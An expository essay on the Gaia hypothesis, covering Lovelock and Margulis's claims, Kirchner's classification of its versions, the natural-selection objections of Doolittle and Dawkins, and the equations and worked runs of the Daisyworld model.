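# The Gaia hypothesis: can a planet regulate its climate with no regulating agent?

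## What the Gaia hypothesis claims

The Gaia hypothesis is the proposal that living things, together with the air, water and rock they interact with, keep the Earth's surface fit for life. James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, first published it in 1972 and then developed it with Lynn Margulis, an American cell biologist. The novelist William Golding suggested the name, after the Greek goddess of the Earth. Scientists have argued since then about whether the hypothesis is true, and almost as much about what it is, because Lovelock made much stronger claims in some versions than in others.

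### From a test for life to a theory of the Earth

The Gaia hypothesis grew out of the search for life on Mars. In 1961 NASA brought Lovelock in to work on instruments for its planetary missions, and he came to doubt the plans for finding life there, which mostly involved testing the soil for microbes like those on Earth. Bauman (1998), in *The Feasibility of a Testable Gaia Hypothesis*, describes how he found an ally in Dian Hitchcock, a philosopher whose job was to check the logic of NASA's life-detection experiments. They proposed studying the planet's air instead.

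Hitchcock and Lovelock (1967) reasoned that organisms keep themselves ordered at the expense of their surroundings. If they take materials from the atmosphere and release waste into it, they push its gases away from chemical equilibrium, the mixture at which reactions between the gases would otherwise settle. One could therefore look for life by looking for gases that ought not to coexist. The Earth's air is about one-fifth oxygen, yet it then contained 1.5 parts per million of methane, which oxygen destroys in the upper atmosphere. Remaking methane from the other gases in the air would take at least four unlikely steps in a row, so something at the surface must be replacing it. The oxygen needs replacing too, since destroying methane uses it up. Assuming that methane lasts no more than a thousand years in the air, Hitchcock and Lovelock calculated that oxygen must enter the atmosphere about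 a hundred times faster than sunlight could release it by splitting water vapour. They concluded that organisms supply both gases. The same method suggested that Mars was lifeless.

Lovelock and Margulis (1974) added the idea of regulation in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*. "Homeostasis" is the physiologist Walter Cannon's word for the way a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. Lovelock and Margulis used "biosphere" to mean all living organisms, and "Gaia" to mean the biosphere plus every part of the Earth it interacts with. They proposed that life, soon after it began, took control of the planetary environment and has kept control ever since.

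They meant this literally. They wrote that if the atmosphere is a contrivance, one may ask what each gas in it is for, as one may ask of a protein in the blood. Methane might carry hydrogen to the upper air, where the hydrogen escapes to space and leaves oxygen behind. They thought organisms produced just enough ammonia to keep rain near the acidity that suits life best, and they doubted that this could be an accident. The title of their paper claims both that the biosphere does the regulating ("by the biosphere") and that the regulating benefits the biosphere ("for the biosphere"), and the second claim caused most of the trouble.

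### The faint young sun

A puzzle about the sun gave the proposal its force. As a star turns hydrogen into helium, its core grows denser and hotter, and the star brightens. Astronomers estimate that the newborn sun was roughly 30 per cent fainter than it is today. The figures were less settled when Lovelock and Margulis wrote, and they cited an increase in brightness of between 30 and 100 per cent since life began.

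A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if sunlight falls to 70 per cent of today's level and nothing else changes, the temperature falls to the fourth root of 0.7, or about 91 per cent, of its present value. For the Earth, that means a drop from a mean of around 288 kelvin (15 °C) to about 263 kelvin (−10 °C). Lovelock and Margulis gave figures of −5 and −16 °C for an early atmosphere of nitrogen and roughly today's carbon dioxide. They noted that the true figure could be lower still, because ice and snow have a high albedo (the fraction of incoming light that a surface reflects), so a frozen planet would absorb less sunlight.

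Yet there is evidence in the rocks of liquid water, and life, some 3.5 billion years ago. Lovelock and Margulis went further and claimed that the oceans had never frozen. Geologists would no longer accept that without exceptions, but the puzzle remains even if the oceans sometimes froze. Something kept the early Earth much warmer than sunlight alone would have, and its effect must have weakened as the sun grew brighter, or the planet would have overheated.

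The obvious candidate is more greenhouse gas in the early air, and Carl Sagan and George Mullen had already suggested ammonia. Lovelock and Margulis accepted that organisms could have produced enough of it, but objected that "mere blind production" would not have been safe. If the supply had failed, or if an organism that consumed ammonia vigorously had evolved, the planet would have begun to cool, ice would have spread, and the ice would have cooled the planet further. They therefore required both a mechanism that could warm the planet and a system that could sense an unfavourable trend and act against it. This is the most important step in the paper and also the weakest, because the supply could have been kept going by luck or by some process in the rocks that responds to temperature without help from life.

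### Steady and regulated

A room's temperature can be steady without being regulated. Suppose a room loses heat through its walls at a rate *k*(*T* − *T*ₒ), where *T* is the temperature inside, *T*ₒ is the temperature outside, and *k* measures how easily heat passes through the walls. If a heater runs at a fixed power *P* with no thermostat, the room settles at *T* = *T*ₒ + *P*/*k*, where the heater supplies heat as fast as the walls lose it. The room stays at that temperature as long as the weather doesn't change. But if the air outside cools by ten degrees, the room also cools by ten degrees, because nothing adjusts the heater to compensate.

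If a thermostat sets the power in proportion to how far the room has dropped below a chosen temperature *T*ₛ, then *P* = *g*(*T*ₛ − *T*). By the same balance, a change in the outdoor temperature now changes the room's temperature by only *k*/(*k* + *g*) as much. If *g* is ten times *k*, a ten-degree drop outside cools the room by less than one degree. The outdoor temperature is the *forcing*, an outside influence on the variable in question. *Regulation* means that the variable stays within a narrow range while the forcing pushes it over a wider one. The thermostat regulates the room through *negative feedback*, a chain of effects that opposes the change that began it. Here, a cooler room gets more heat. If the thermostat were wired backwards, *g* would be negative, and a cooler room would get less heat and cool further. This is *positive feedback*, which enlarges the change that began it.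 Ice spreading on a cooling planet is another example.

Regulation is therefore a matter of degree, and one can measure it only by disturbing the system. Lovelock and Margulis recognized this. Physiologists can tell that the human body regulates its temperature because its core temperature stays constant while the surroundings range from 0 to 45 °C. Nobody can run that test on a planet, but the sun's brightening has been a similar test of Earth's climate.

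The chemistry of the air is weaker evidence for Gaia than Lovelock thought. In *Gaia as seen through the atmosphere* (1983), Lovelock took it as a sign of a control system that the atmosphere's mixture of reactive gases has lasted far longer than any one gas stays in the air. But a mixture can persist without a control system, just as a heater without a thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature. If organisms give off methane at a constant rate, and oxidation removes it roughly in proportion to how much there is, the amount will settle at a fixed level and remain there. If production doubled, that level would roughly double.

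Two further terms concern where a useful effect comes from. An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured what it does. A *by-product* is an effect of a trait that played no part in the trait's being selected. In the heating example, the thermostat turns on the heat because somebody built it to do so, but the boiler also warms the cupboard it stands in, which nobody built it to do. Both kinds of effect can be useful, so usefulness is not enough to distinguish them. The 1974 paper blurs the distinction by defining Gaia as an "active adaptive control system". Meynell and Lopez point out in *Gaia* that it is unclear which sense of "adaptive" Lovelock and Margulis had in mind. Engineers call a controller adaptive if it adjusts itself, whereas for evolutionary biologists the word implies a history of selection.

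### Kirchner's versions

James Kirchner, an earth scientist at Berkeley, did the most to separate the hypothesis into its several distinct claims. In *The Gaia hypothesis*, Kirchner (1989) found that these ranged from the self-evident to the highly speculative. The versions usually associated with his classification are set out below, with the kind of evidence that would support or undermine each.

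| Version | Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | Life affects the chemistry and climate of its surroundings | Gases at levels that no lifeless process can supply | A living planet whose air lifeless chemistry fully explains |
| Coevolutionary | Life and its surroundings each shape the other's development | New conditions, made by organisms, that change which organisms do well | Organisms whose evolution takes no imprint from earlier life's effects |
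| Homeostatic | Life's effects on the whole stabilise the environment | Disturbances that shrink because of how organisms respond | Disturbances that grow because of how organisms respond |
| Teleological | Life regulates the environment for the biosphere's sake | A process that preserves regulation because the whole biosphere gains by it | Regulation that needs no such process to explain it |
| Optimising | Life holds conditions at the best for life | An independent measure of "best", and a tendency towards it | Large regions that life itself keeps poor |

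Hardly anyone disputes the influential and coevolutionary versions. The history of oxygen is enough to establish both. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which poisoned many of the organisms then alive or drove them into airless mud. Kirchner objected that such facts had been familiar since the nineteenth century, so evidence for them did not support the bolder claims made under the same name.

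He divided the homeostatic version further. In the passages that Bauman quotes, the weak form holds that the dominant interactions between life and its surroundings are stabilising, and the strong form holds that they make the environment "significantly more stable than it would have been without life". The strong form claims more because it compares the Earth with a lifeless Earth, but it is also very hard to test because there is no lifeless Earth to observe. Kirchner argued that a stable climate is not evidence by itself, because it may have been stable regardless of what organisms did.

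Kirchner also suspected that Gaia's supporters would count anything as confirmation. Lovelock had cited life's survival of the rise of oxygen as a success for Gaia. Kirchner asked what could be evidence against the hypothesis if the most destabilising thing life ever did and the relative calm since then are both evidence for it. He required a hypothesis to predict things that accepted theory does not, and to specify what one should observe if it is false, a standard Serrelli (2013) quotes at length in *The Gaia narrative and its link with symbiosis and symbiogenesis*.

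Lovelock (1989) replied that the Gaia hypothesis does make risky predictions, for instance that oxygen has stayed close to its present level for as long as there have been land plants. Evidence could disprove this prediction, but confirming it would not establish that life kept oxygen steady.

The objection that the hypothesis cannot be tested seems overdone, and the best evidence against it is Kirchner's own later work. In *The Gaia Hypothesis*, Kirchner (2003) compared the homeostatic version with measurements. Carbon dioxide in the air had risen by about 35 per cent since pre-industrial times, while the carbon taken up by life on land had risen by only about 2 per cent of the total passing through it each year. A change of 3 or 4 per cent in the flows between air, land and sea would have prevented the rise. On this evidence, living things do not tightly regulate carbon dioxide, at least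 over a century or two. Slower regulation could still exist, and the brightening of the sun is a problem over billions of years.

The optimising version is the weakest. Conditions that are best for one organism kill another, so "best for life" has no clear meaning unless one specifies which life. Even when the phrase can be given a rough meaning, some evidence counts against the claim. Across most of the surface ocean, an area covering more than half the globe, plankton have depleted the nutrients so thoroughly that Kirchner describes the result as almost a biological desert. He also noticed that the optimising and homeostatic versions conflict. Organisms that improve their own surroundings multiply and so improve them further, which is positive feedback. The conflict is not total, since a population that warms its surroundings past its preferred temperature will start to shrink. Still, a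 change that benefits the organisms causing it does not necessarily stabilise their environment.

### What Lovelock came to mean

Lovelock's wording moved down this scale over about twenty years. In a 1972 letter quoted by Bauman, he wrote that life had acquired the capacity "to control the global environment to suit its needs". In *Homeostatic Tendencies of the Earth's Atmosphere*, the companion to the 1974 paper, living things expend energy "to actively maintain" the conditions that suit them best. As late as 1982, Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson still wrote of an optimum "by and for the biosphere". These statements match the teleological and optimising versions almost word for word, so readers understandably took them that way. Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour observe in *Life on Earth is hard to spot* that a planet with a goal seemed to call for an engineer or designer,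 and there was none.

Lovelock's account of how the planet regulates itself changed during the 1980s. In 1983 he still described living things as "actively seeking to keep the environment optimal for life", but the same paper introduced Daisyworld, a model planet whose daisies steady its temperature without foresight or planning. In *The Ages of Gaia* (1988), living things still do the regulating, but "automatically and unconsciously", in a passage that the University of Michigan's *A Goddess of the Earth?* (2017) reproduces. In 1989 Lovelock conceded that the early papers had been "sometimes poetic, rather than scientific". He now described life and its material environment as evolving together, so closely linked that their histories are one, and he called "the self-regulation of climate and chemistry" an "emergent property" of the pair, meaning one that neither has alone. He also wrote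 of a state "tolerable" for life instead of an optimum. By 1995, in a passage that Kirchner quotes, he was calling the original statement of the hypothesis "wrong".

In the later wording, the coupled system of life, air, sea and rock does the regulating, rather than life alone, and it doesn't do so for anyone's benefit. Biologists and modellers have since argued mostly about this homeostatic version, asking whether the effects of life make the Earth's surface steadier than it would otherwise be, without anything aiming at that result. Reviewing Lovelock in the London Review of Books in 2015, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith granted that some feedbacks help life to continue, but only as fortunate by-products, so that finding one gives no reason to expect another.

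If the Gaia hypothesis no longer claims that regulation serves a purpose, it needs another explanation for why life's effects should oppose a disturbance rather than enlarge it. In animals, natural selection explains temperature regulation, because animals that kept their temperature stable left more offspring than those that did not. Selection can't explain regulation by the biosphere in the same way, because there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring.

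## Why natural selection seems unable to produce a self-regulating planet

Two biologists published this objection soon after Lovelock's first book on Gaia appeared in 1979. W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist at Dalhousie University in Canada, made it in an essay, "Is Nature Really Motherly?", in the spring of 1981. Richard Dawkins, the Oxford zoologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene*, followed in 1982 with a short passage in *The Extended Phenotype*. Doolittle was a close friend of Margulis and had helped to prove her theory that some parts of complex cells descend from free-living bacteria. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2022) recalled that Lovelock's book "both delighted and infuriated" him, because it was charming about life on Earth but "deeply wrongheaded" about evolution. After The New York Review of Books rejected his essay, Margulis helped him publish it in the magazine *CoEvolution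 Quarterly*, which printed replies from her and Lovelock after it.

Lovelock had not explained how the planet came to regulate itself, so Doolittle supplied the only account he thought a biologist could take seriously, which was natural selection. A beehive stays at a steady temperature because selection has shaped the behaviour of individual bees. If Gaia works the same way, organisms that help maintain it must leave more offspring, on average, than organisms that do not. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, finds that neither Lovelock nor Margulis, in their replies, explained why keeping the planet habitable would help an organism leave more descendants than its rivals. Lovelock appealed to emergent phenomena in the climate, and Margulis to sources of variation that Darwinians had underrated.

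### The argument

Taken together, Doolittle's and Dawkins's objections amount to this:

1. Complex regulation keeps the Earth's surface fit for life, and complex regulation needs an explanation.
2. Natural selection is the only known process that produces complex adaptations.
3. Selection can shape a thing only if it belongs to a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on the traits that affect their success.
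4. The Earth belongs to no such population. It has one biosphere, and that biosphere has no offspring.
5. So the Earth's regulation is not an adaptation of the Earth.

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions used in the third step. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that differ. Suppose that rabbits in a cold valley differ in the thickness of their fur, that rabbits with thicker fur rear more young, and that the young inherit their parents' coats. The average coat will thicken over the generations. It won't if all the rabbits have the same fur, if fur doesn't affect how many young they rear, or if the young don't inherit their parents' coats.

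In *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, Bourrat (2023) uses an equation from the theorist George Price to write these conditions as a product. Selection changes a trait's average value by *H*² × *β* × *V*, where *V* is the trait's variance in the population, *β* is its effect on reproductive success, and *H*² measures how closely offspring resemble their parents. If any of the three is zero, selection has no effect. In a population of one planet, *V* is zero, so selection among planets has no effect, however well the planet regulates itself.

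The conclusion needs only the third and fourth steps and the definition of an adaptation. The first two steps matter to anyone who wants to go further and doubt that the Earth regulates itself at all. That doubt requires assuming that only selection could produce this kind of regulation, which is a much stronger claim than the one about complex adaptations.

### A universe of dead planets

Dawkins argued that natural selection could have built the Earth's regulation, as it built the regulation of body temperature, only if there were rival biospheres on other planets and those that regulated badly died out. The universe would have to be "full of dead planets whose homeostatic regulation systems had ...", with a handful of well-regulated ones scattered among them (quoted in Meynell and Lopez). Dawkins thought this improbable and added that it would still not be enough, because the successful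 planets would also have to spawn copies of their life on new planets.

Most of the power of natural selection comes from reproduction. Suppose good regulation takes ten separate features, and a planet has a one in ten chance of acquiring each. If planets never reproduce, only about one in ten billion will have all ten. But if a planet with the first feature can make many copies of itself, about one in ten of the copies will acquire the second feature, and those can multiply in turn. Selection can then build up the full set through a series of fairly ordinary events.

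Astronomers knew of no planets beyond the solar system in 1982, and they now know of thousands. *Gaia as Solaris* (2022) therefore raises the question of how far-fetched Dawkins's universe was, and points out that a planet where life starts very slowly would look dead for a very long time. But a planet where life has yet to begin has not failed to regulate itself. Even a galaxy of failed biospheres would provide only rivals, and natural selection also requires offspring. Boyle allows that biospheres might reproduce one day, but that could not explain any regulation the Earth already has.

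Doolittle has since changed his mind about Gaia and now argues that persistence can substitute for reproduction. But in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, he concedes that Dawkins was right that Gaia cannot reproduce. All living things descend from a single ancestral organism or species, and the group containing all its descendants cannot have separate offspring, because any new descendant is part of the group.

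### The trouble with cheats

Dawkins also considered whether regulation could evolve without other planets, through ordinary selection favouring organisms on this one that help to regulate it. He doubted that anyone could make a model of this work, because organisms that use their own resources to improve conditions for everybody would lose ground to rivals that "exploit their public-spirited colleagues and contribute nothing to the general welfare". Biologists call such a rival a *cheat*, meaning an organism that enjoys a shared benefit without helping to produce it.

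Suppose that some marine microbes give off a gas that cools an overheated planet, that making the gas reduces their growth by 1 per cent, and that the cooling benefits every microbe equally. Let *p* be the fraction of the population that makes the gas, and let the cooling multiply every microbe's growth by 1 + *bp*, where *b* is the size of the benefit. In each generation, the non-makers multiply by 1 + *bp* and the makers by 0.99 × (1 + *bp*). The benefit cancels out of the ratio of makers to non-makers, so that ratio falls by 1 per cent every generation, whatever the value of *b*.

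If the makers start as 99 per cent of the population, there are 99 of them to every cheat. They still make up 97 per cent after 100 generations, but fall to half after about 457. After 1,000 generations, the ratio of makers to cheats is 99 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0043, and makers are 0.4 per cent of the population. A microbe that divides once a day goes through 1,000 generations in less than three years.

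The planet has lost nearly all its cooling, and every microbe is worse off than at the start. The makers don't recover, because the heat harms them as much as it harms the cheats. Doolittle added in 1981 that the penalty for upsetting the climate might take thousands or millions of years to arrive, and by then what he called "irresponsible mutants" would have replaced every responsible member of the species.

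This result depends on the assumption that everyone shares the benefit equally. Suppose that the makers also cool their own immediate surroundings, and that this raises their growth by a further fraction *d*. The ratio of makers to cheats is then multiplied by 0.99 × (1 + *d*) in each generation, so the makers gain ground if *d* exceeds about 1.01 per cent. A gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere gives its makers no such private advantage, but a plant that shades or warms its own patch of ground may well get one. Modellers have since added cheats to Daisyworld to test how well it still regulates itself.

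Makers can also do well if the population is divided into groups. Take two ponds of 100 microbes each, one with 90 makers and the other with 10. Making a useful substance slows growth by 1 per cent, as before, and the substance raises growth only within its own pond, by 50 per cent multiplied by the makers' share. After one round of growth, makers have slipped from 90 to 89.9 per cent in the first pond and from 10 to 9.9 per cent in the second. But the first pond now holds about 144 microbes and the second only about 105, so makers have risen from 50 to 56 per cent of the total. Cheats would eventually take over both ponds if they stayed separate, but makers can keep gaining if the microbes regularly mix and settle new ponds that again differ in their share of makers.

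This is *group selection*, and most biologists had a low opinion of it when Dawkins cited its "notorious difficulties". They now accept that selection can act at several levels at once, and Bourrat argues that Dawkins dismissed the possibility too quickly. Price's equation has a second term for changes inside each member of the population, which can include the effects of selection among that member's parts. Selection among the Earth's parts, such as ecosystems, could therefore change the Earth as a whole without any selection among planets.

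This weakens the objection, but I would be misleading to call it an answer for the atmosphere.

A gas that spreads around the globe in effect puts every microbe in the same pond, leaving no differences between ponds for selection to act on. Ecosystems also pass on their traits poorly. In the pond example, the microbes inherit the trait and the ponds only sort them. For ecosystems to evolve adaptations of their own, new ecosystems would have to resemble particular old ones. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, quotes Godfrey-Smith's warning that "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all". If a new pond draws its organisms from fifty older ones, and its character is the average of theirs, each older pond contributes only a fiftieth of that character, so a successful pond passes on very little of what made it successful.

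### Oxygen costs nothing extra

The cheat argument applies only where an organism would save resources by not contributing, and some of life's largest effects on the planet offer no such saving. Plants, algae and some bacteria split water to get the hydrogen they need to turn carbon dioxide into sugar, and they release oxygen as waste. A mutant that stopped giving off oxygen would gain nothing, because it would have to stop splitting water and would lose its means of making food.

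When a gas is a by-product of feeding, the disadvantage in the earlier calculation is zero or even negative. If a way of feeding raises an organism's growth by 1 per cent, selection will spread the organisms that use it from 1 per cent of the population to 99.5 per cent in 1,000 generations, and whatever gas they give off will increase with them.

The same calculation applies if the gas is a poison. In the London Review of Books, Godfrey-Smith considers a new behaviour or chemical that helps the members of one species but would doom life on Earth if it became common, and observes that this danger "won't stop its becoming common". We can infer from life's survival that no sufficiently deadly trait has arisen, but not that anything prevented one from arising. By-products are exempt from the cheat argument only because selection doesn't act on their effects on the planet, so those effects can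 as easily be harmful as beneficial.

Dawkins reversed Lovelock's reasoning, using oxygen as his example. *Planetary cybernetics timeline* quotes his suggestion that selection has fitted us to breathe oxygen "partly because there is so much of it about". Organisms adapt to the conditions they find, so a good match between life and its surroundings is no evidence that life arranged the surroundings. Adaptation explains much of why the Earth seems so well suited to life. It does less to explain why the planet has kept liquid water for billions of years, because no known organism can grow without it.

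### Regulation without selection for it

A by-product can regulate conditions only if its amount changes in the right direction when they change. Nitrogen in the sea is an example. Plankton need nitrogen and phosphorus in a roughly fixed proportion, about sixteen atoms to one. Most of them cannot use nitrogen gas, but a few microbes can "fix" it, turning it into a form that living things can use. When usable nitrogen runs short, the fixers can still grow while their competitors cannot, and their remains add usable nitrogen to the water. When usable nitrogen is plentiful, the fixers lose their advantage because fixing takes a lot of energy, and the supply falls. This negative feedback arises from each microbe simply growing where it can.

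Boyle notes that Gaia's strongest advocates and harshest critics have both studied this case closely. They disagree more about what to call the mechanism than about how it works. Toby Tyrrell, an oceanographer and one of the critics, attributes the match between the chemistry of plankton and seawater to feedbacks on the conditions in which different organisms can grow. He denies that it resembles the regulation inside a body, and he is right that no one has shown selection for the outcome. But the ratio is regulated in the sense that matters here, because the feedback opposes disturbances to it.

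Regulation can arise without life, design or natural selection. Boyle mentions the natural nuclear reactor at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, where uranium ore sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago. Groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going. When the reaction grew too hot, it boiled the water away and died down. When the rock cooled, the water returned and the reaction resumed.

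Selection may well be necessary for complex adaptations such as the eye, then, but not for regulation. Much depends on how complex the Earth's regulation is. A few simple feedbacks could plausibly arise as by-products. Dozens of feedbacks, each adjusted to the others, would be much harder to attribute to chance. Bourrat reports that Lovelock and Margulis thought a chance origin would be miraculous, but they were assuming a degree of organisation that nobody has established.

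In 1981 Doolittle accepted that some of Lovelock's feedback loops existed, but he doubted that natural selection had created them, "or that they are anything but accidental". The argument he shared with Dawkins therefore counts against the idea that regulation is an adaptation of the planet, but leaves open whether life's effects stabilise the planet.

The argument does remove one reason to expect that, if we find one process that stabilises the Earth, there will be others. Godfrey-Smith compares the Earth with a newly discovered animal. If we found one way in which the animal kept itself alive, we would expect to find many others, because selection has been improving defences throughout its ancestry. We might also expect it to cope with some problems it had never met. The Earth has not been through a comparable process, so we lack this reason to expect it to cope with a new disturbance.

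This seems to me the most damaging part of the case, though it assumes that accident is the only alternative to selection.

In *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, Lenton (2025) proposes a physical alternative to natural selection, in which a complex system with a source of variation and some memory of its past states will most probably move towards greater size, diversity and stability. If so, stabilising feedbacks could be common without being adaptations.

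### An organism without offspring

Meynell and Lopez defend Lovelock's boldest comparison, that the Earth is an organism. They accept that the planet is not a *Darwinian individual*, meaning a member of a population that can evolve by natural selection, but they deny that an organism has to be one. Following Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Subrena Smith, they define an organism as a system of different parts that work together to maintain its structure, using energy and materials from outside while its own material is replaced. This definition does not require an organism to reproduce.

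Their main example is the *holobiont*, an animal or plant together with the microbes that live in and on it. A person needs gut bacteria to stay healthy, and the two work in many ways as a unit. Yet people pick up their bacteria from many sources, so they do not inherit the whole combination from their parents. If a holobiont can be an organism without reproducing as a unit, the Earth's lack of offspring does not rule it out as an organism either.

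Godfrey-Smith accepts the principle but disagrees about the Earth. He allows that a cow with its bacteria may count as an organism, and that an acacia tree with the ants that live in it and defend it is something like one, although in both cases the partners reproduce separately. But he treats being an organism as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the parts cooperate and how little they conflict. The Earth scores low on this scale, since its pockets of close cooperation evolved through competition with everything around them.

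The acacia also shows why the reply does little to explain regulation. Acacias evolved hollow homes for ants because trees that housed ants left more offspring than those that did not. The partnership does not reproduce as a unit, but the trees and ants do reproduce, and the partnership helps each compete with its own kind. An organism that cools the whole planet gains no such advantage over its rivals. Meynell and Lopez suggest that the Earth's traits are adaptations to the extent that its surroundings have shaped it to persist, but the sun and moon can shape a planet without any selection. Calling the Earth an organism may be defensible, but it does not explain why the Earth's feedbacks should be stabilising.

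Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) offer a different reply in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, arguing that a theory of Gaia must be consistent with natural selection, as it must be with chemistry and physics, but that selection need not explain it. Similarly, the peacock's tail is consistent with particle physics, but nobody expects to derive it from particle physics. This is a reasonable standard, and it moves the burden of proof onto Gaia's supporters, who need to show how organisms that evolve only for their own reproductive advantage could stabilize a planet.

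Lovelock accepted that burden. In 1983 he remarked that geochemists had tended to ignore the hypothesis, whereas Doolittle and Dawkins had been prepared to criticise it openly. He and Watson developed the model planet Daisyworld to answer the two critics.

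## How Daisyworld regulates its temperature

Lovelock (2003) recalled coming to accept that Doolittle and Dawkins were right about selection, while still believing that "something keeps the Earth habitable". Late in 1981 he wrote a computer model of an imaginary planet whose only life is dark and light daisies. He intended it to show that a planet could regulate its temperature in a way consistent with natural selection, not as a blueprint for the Earth. Watson and Lovelock (1983) published the equations in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment: the parable of Daisyworld*.

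Daisyworld orbits a star that slowly brightens, as the sun does. It has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, so its temperature depends only on the star's brightness and how much light the surface reflects. Black daisies absorb more light than the bare grey ground, so they are warmer than it, while white daisies reflect more and are cooler. Water and nutrients are plentiful, so temperature alone determines how fast a daisy can grow, and both colours grow best at the same temperature.

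### The equations

Let *b* and *w* be the fractions of the planet's surface under black and white daisies, and let *x* be the fraction that is still bare. In the 1983 runs all the ground is fertile, so *x* = 1 − *b* − *w*. The two populations change over time *t* at these rates:

d*b*/d*t* = *b*(*xβ* − *γ*)

d*w*/d*t* = *w*(*xβ* − *γ*)

The death rate, *γ*, is 0.3 per unit of time for both colours. The growth rate, *β*, differs between them because they are at different temperatures. It is multiplied by *x* because seeds need bare ground, so growth slows as the planet fills up. Lovelock took these equations from work by R. N. Carter and S. D. Prince, who had adapted them from epidemic theory. Daisies spread into bare ground much as an infection spreads among people who have not yet had it. Lovelock told the Daily Telegraph in 1991 that his copy of *Nature* had fallen open at the article one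 Christmas, which saved him several days of derivation, and that the model ran as soon as he put the equations in.

The growth rate depends on the local temperature *T*ₗ, the temperature in °C where the daisy stands:

*β* = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*ₗ)²

This curve is a symmetrical hump with a maximum of 1 at 22.5 °C, falling to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. Nothing grows outside those limits. The constant 0.003265 is 1/17.5², which puts each limit 17.5 degrees from the best temperature. Because daisies also die, a few daisies on an otherwise empty planet will multiply only if *β* is above 0.3, which requires a local temperature between about 8 and 37 °C.

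The planet's albedo, *A*, is the average over its three kinds of surface. Bare ground reflects half the light that falls on it, black daisies a quarter and white daisies three-quarters:

*A* = 0.5*x* + 0.25*b* + 0.75*w*

The planet as a whole radiates as much energy as it absorbs, which fixes its overall temperature *T*ₑ:

*σ*(*T*ₑ + 273)⁴ = *SL*(1 − *A*)

The left side is the heat that a surface at that temperature gives off, where *σ* is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The right side is the sunlight that the planet absorbs, where *S* is 917 watts per square metre and *L* is the star's brightness as a multiple of a standard value. The Earth receives only about 342 watts per square metre on average. Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) explain in *Daisyworld*, a review of work on the model, that the imaginary planet needs a higher figure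 because it reflects more light than the Earth and lacks the Earth's greenhouse effect.

The last equation gives the temperature of each patch of ground:

*T*ₗ = *q*′(*A* − *A*ₗ) + *T*ₑ

*A*ₗ is the albedo of the patch. Patches darker than the planet's average are warmer than average, and paler ones are cooler. *q*′ measures how well the patches are insulated from each other and is set at 20 °C. The albedos of black and white daisies differ by 0.5, so black daisies are always 20 × 0.5 = 10 °C warmer than white ones. Watson and Lovelock also give a more exact version using fourth powers, but the temperatures from the two versions normally differ by less than 2 °C.

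If *q*′ were zero, heat would spread so freely that every patch would have the same temperature. Black and white daisies would then always grow equally fast, and selection could not favour either colour. Local temperature differences therefore give daisies a private advantage from changing their surroundings, which gas-making microbes lack.

### On a cold planet and on a hot one

Suppose that the star is at 0.8 of its standard brightness and the planet is almost bare. The ground is at 10.6 °C. A stray black daisy is at 15.6 °C and grows at a rate of 0.84, well above the death rate. A stray white daisy is at 5.6 °C, barely inside the viability range, and grows at only 0.07. Black daisies spread and white ones dwindle. (Watson and Lovelock gave any missing colour a fresh start of 1 per cent cover each time they changed the brightness, so neither could disappear for good.)

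As black daisies spread, they darken the planet. It absorbs more light and warms, and the warmth makes the black daisies grow faster. This is positive feedback, and in 1989 Lovelock described the result as an explosive growth of both temperature and dark daisies. The growth stops when the daisies become too warm and begin to run out of bare ground. Without white daisies, black ones would eventually cover 59 per cent of the planet and heat it to 29.5 °C. The black daisies would be at 31.6 °C, about nine degrees above the temperature at which they grow best.

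But in those conditions a white daisy would be at an almost ideal 21.6 °C. White daisies therefore spread, reflect more light and cool the planet. The cooling helps black daisies grow and slows the growth of white ones, until neither colour can increase its share. The planet settles at 24.6 °C, about 14 degrees warmer than it would be without life.

In the hot case, the planet has settled at 21.8 °C under standard brightness when the brightness suddenly rises to 1.2. Before the daisies respond, the planet heats to 35.6 °C. The black daisies reach 41.2 °C and stop growing. The white daisies, at 31.2 °C, could still grow at a rate of 0.75, but there is so little bare ground that they too decline slightly at first. As the black daisies die, they leave bare ground that is paler than they were, so the planet begins to cool. White daisies spread onto this ground and cool the planet further. Eventually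 it is cool enough for a small population of black daisies to sustain itself, and the temperature settles at 20.1 °C.

In both cases the colour better suited to the new conditions spreads, which counteracts the change in the planet's temperature. A daisy's colour helps the daisy by warming or cooling it, and the effect on the planet is a by-product.

The sign of the feedback in Daisyworld depends on temperature as well as daisy colour. When black daisies are too cold, spreading improves their conditions and they spread further, but when they are too hot, spreading makes their conditions worse. The narrator of the Open University's *Daisyworld*, a teaching programme in which Lovelock takes part, misleadingly calls the warming by black daisies positive feedback and the cooling by white ones negative feedback.

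Black daisies can therefore regulate the temperature without any white ones. When the brightness rises from 0.8 to 1.0, a bare planet warms from 10.6 to 26.9 °C, but a planet with only black daisies warms from 29.5 to 32.3 °C. Black daisy cover falls from 59 to 15 per cent of the surface, which offsets most of the extra sunlight. Watson and Lovelock also ran this case and concluded that regulation in their model comes from the humped growth curve. Whether life warms or cools the planet, it eventually pushes the temperature into a range where more life means slower growth. With both colours present, the planet stays closer to the best temperature, and regulation works over a much wider range of sunlight.

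### Why the daisies end up at 27.5 and 17.5 °C

When both populations are steady, the brackets in the growth equations must equal zero, so *xβ* = *γ* for both black and white daisies. They share the same bare ground, *x*, and have the same death rate, *γ*, so their growth rates, *β*, must be equal. Because the growth curve is symmetrical and black daisies are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones, their growth rates can be equal only if their temperatures are equally far on either side of the optimum. Black daisies must therefore be at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C, each five degrees from the optimum.

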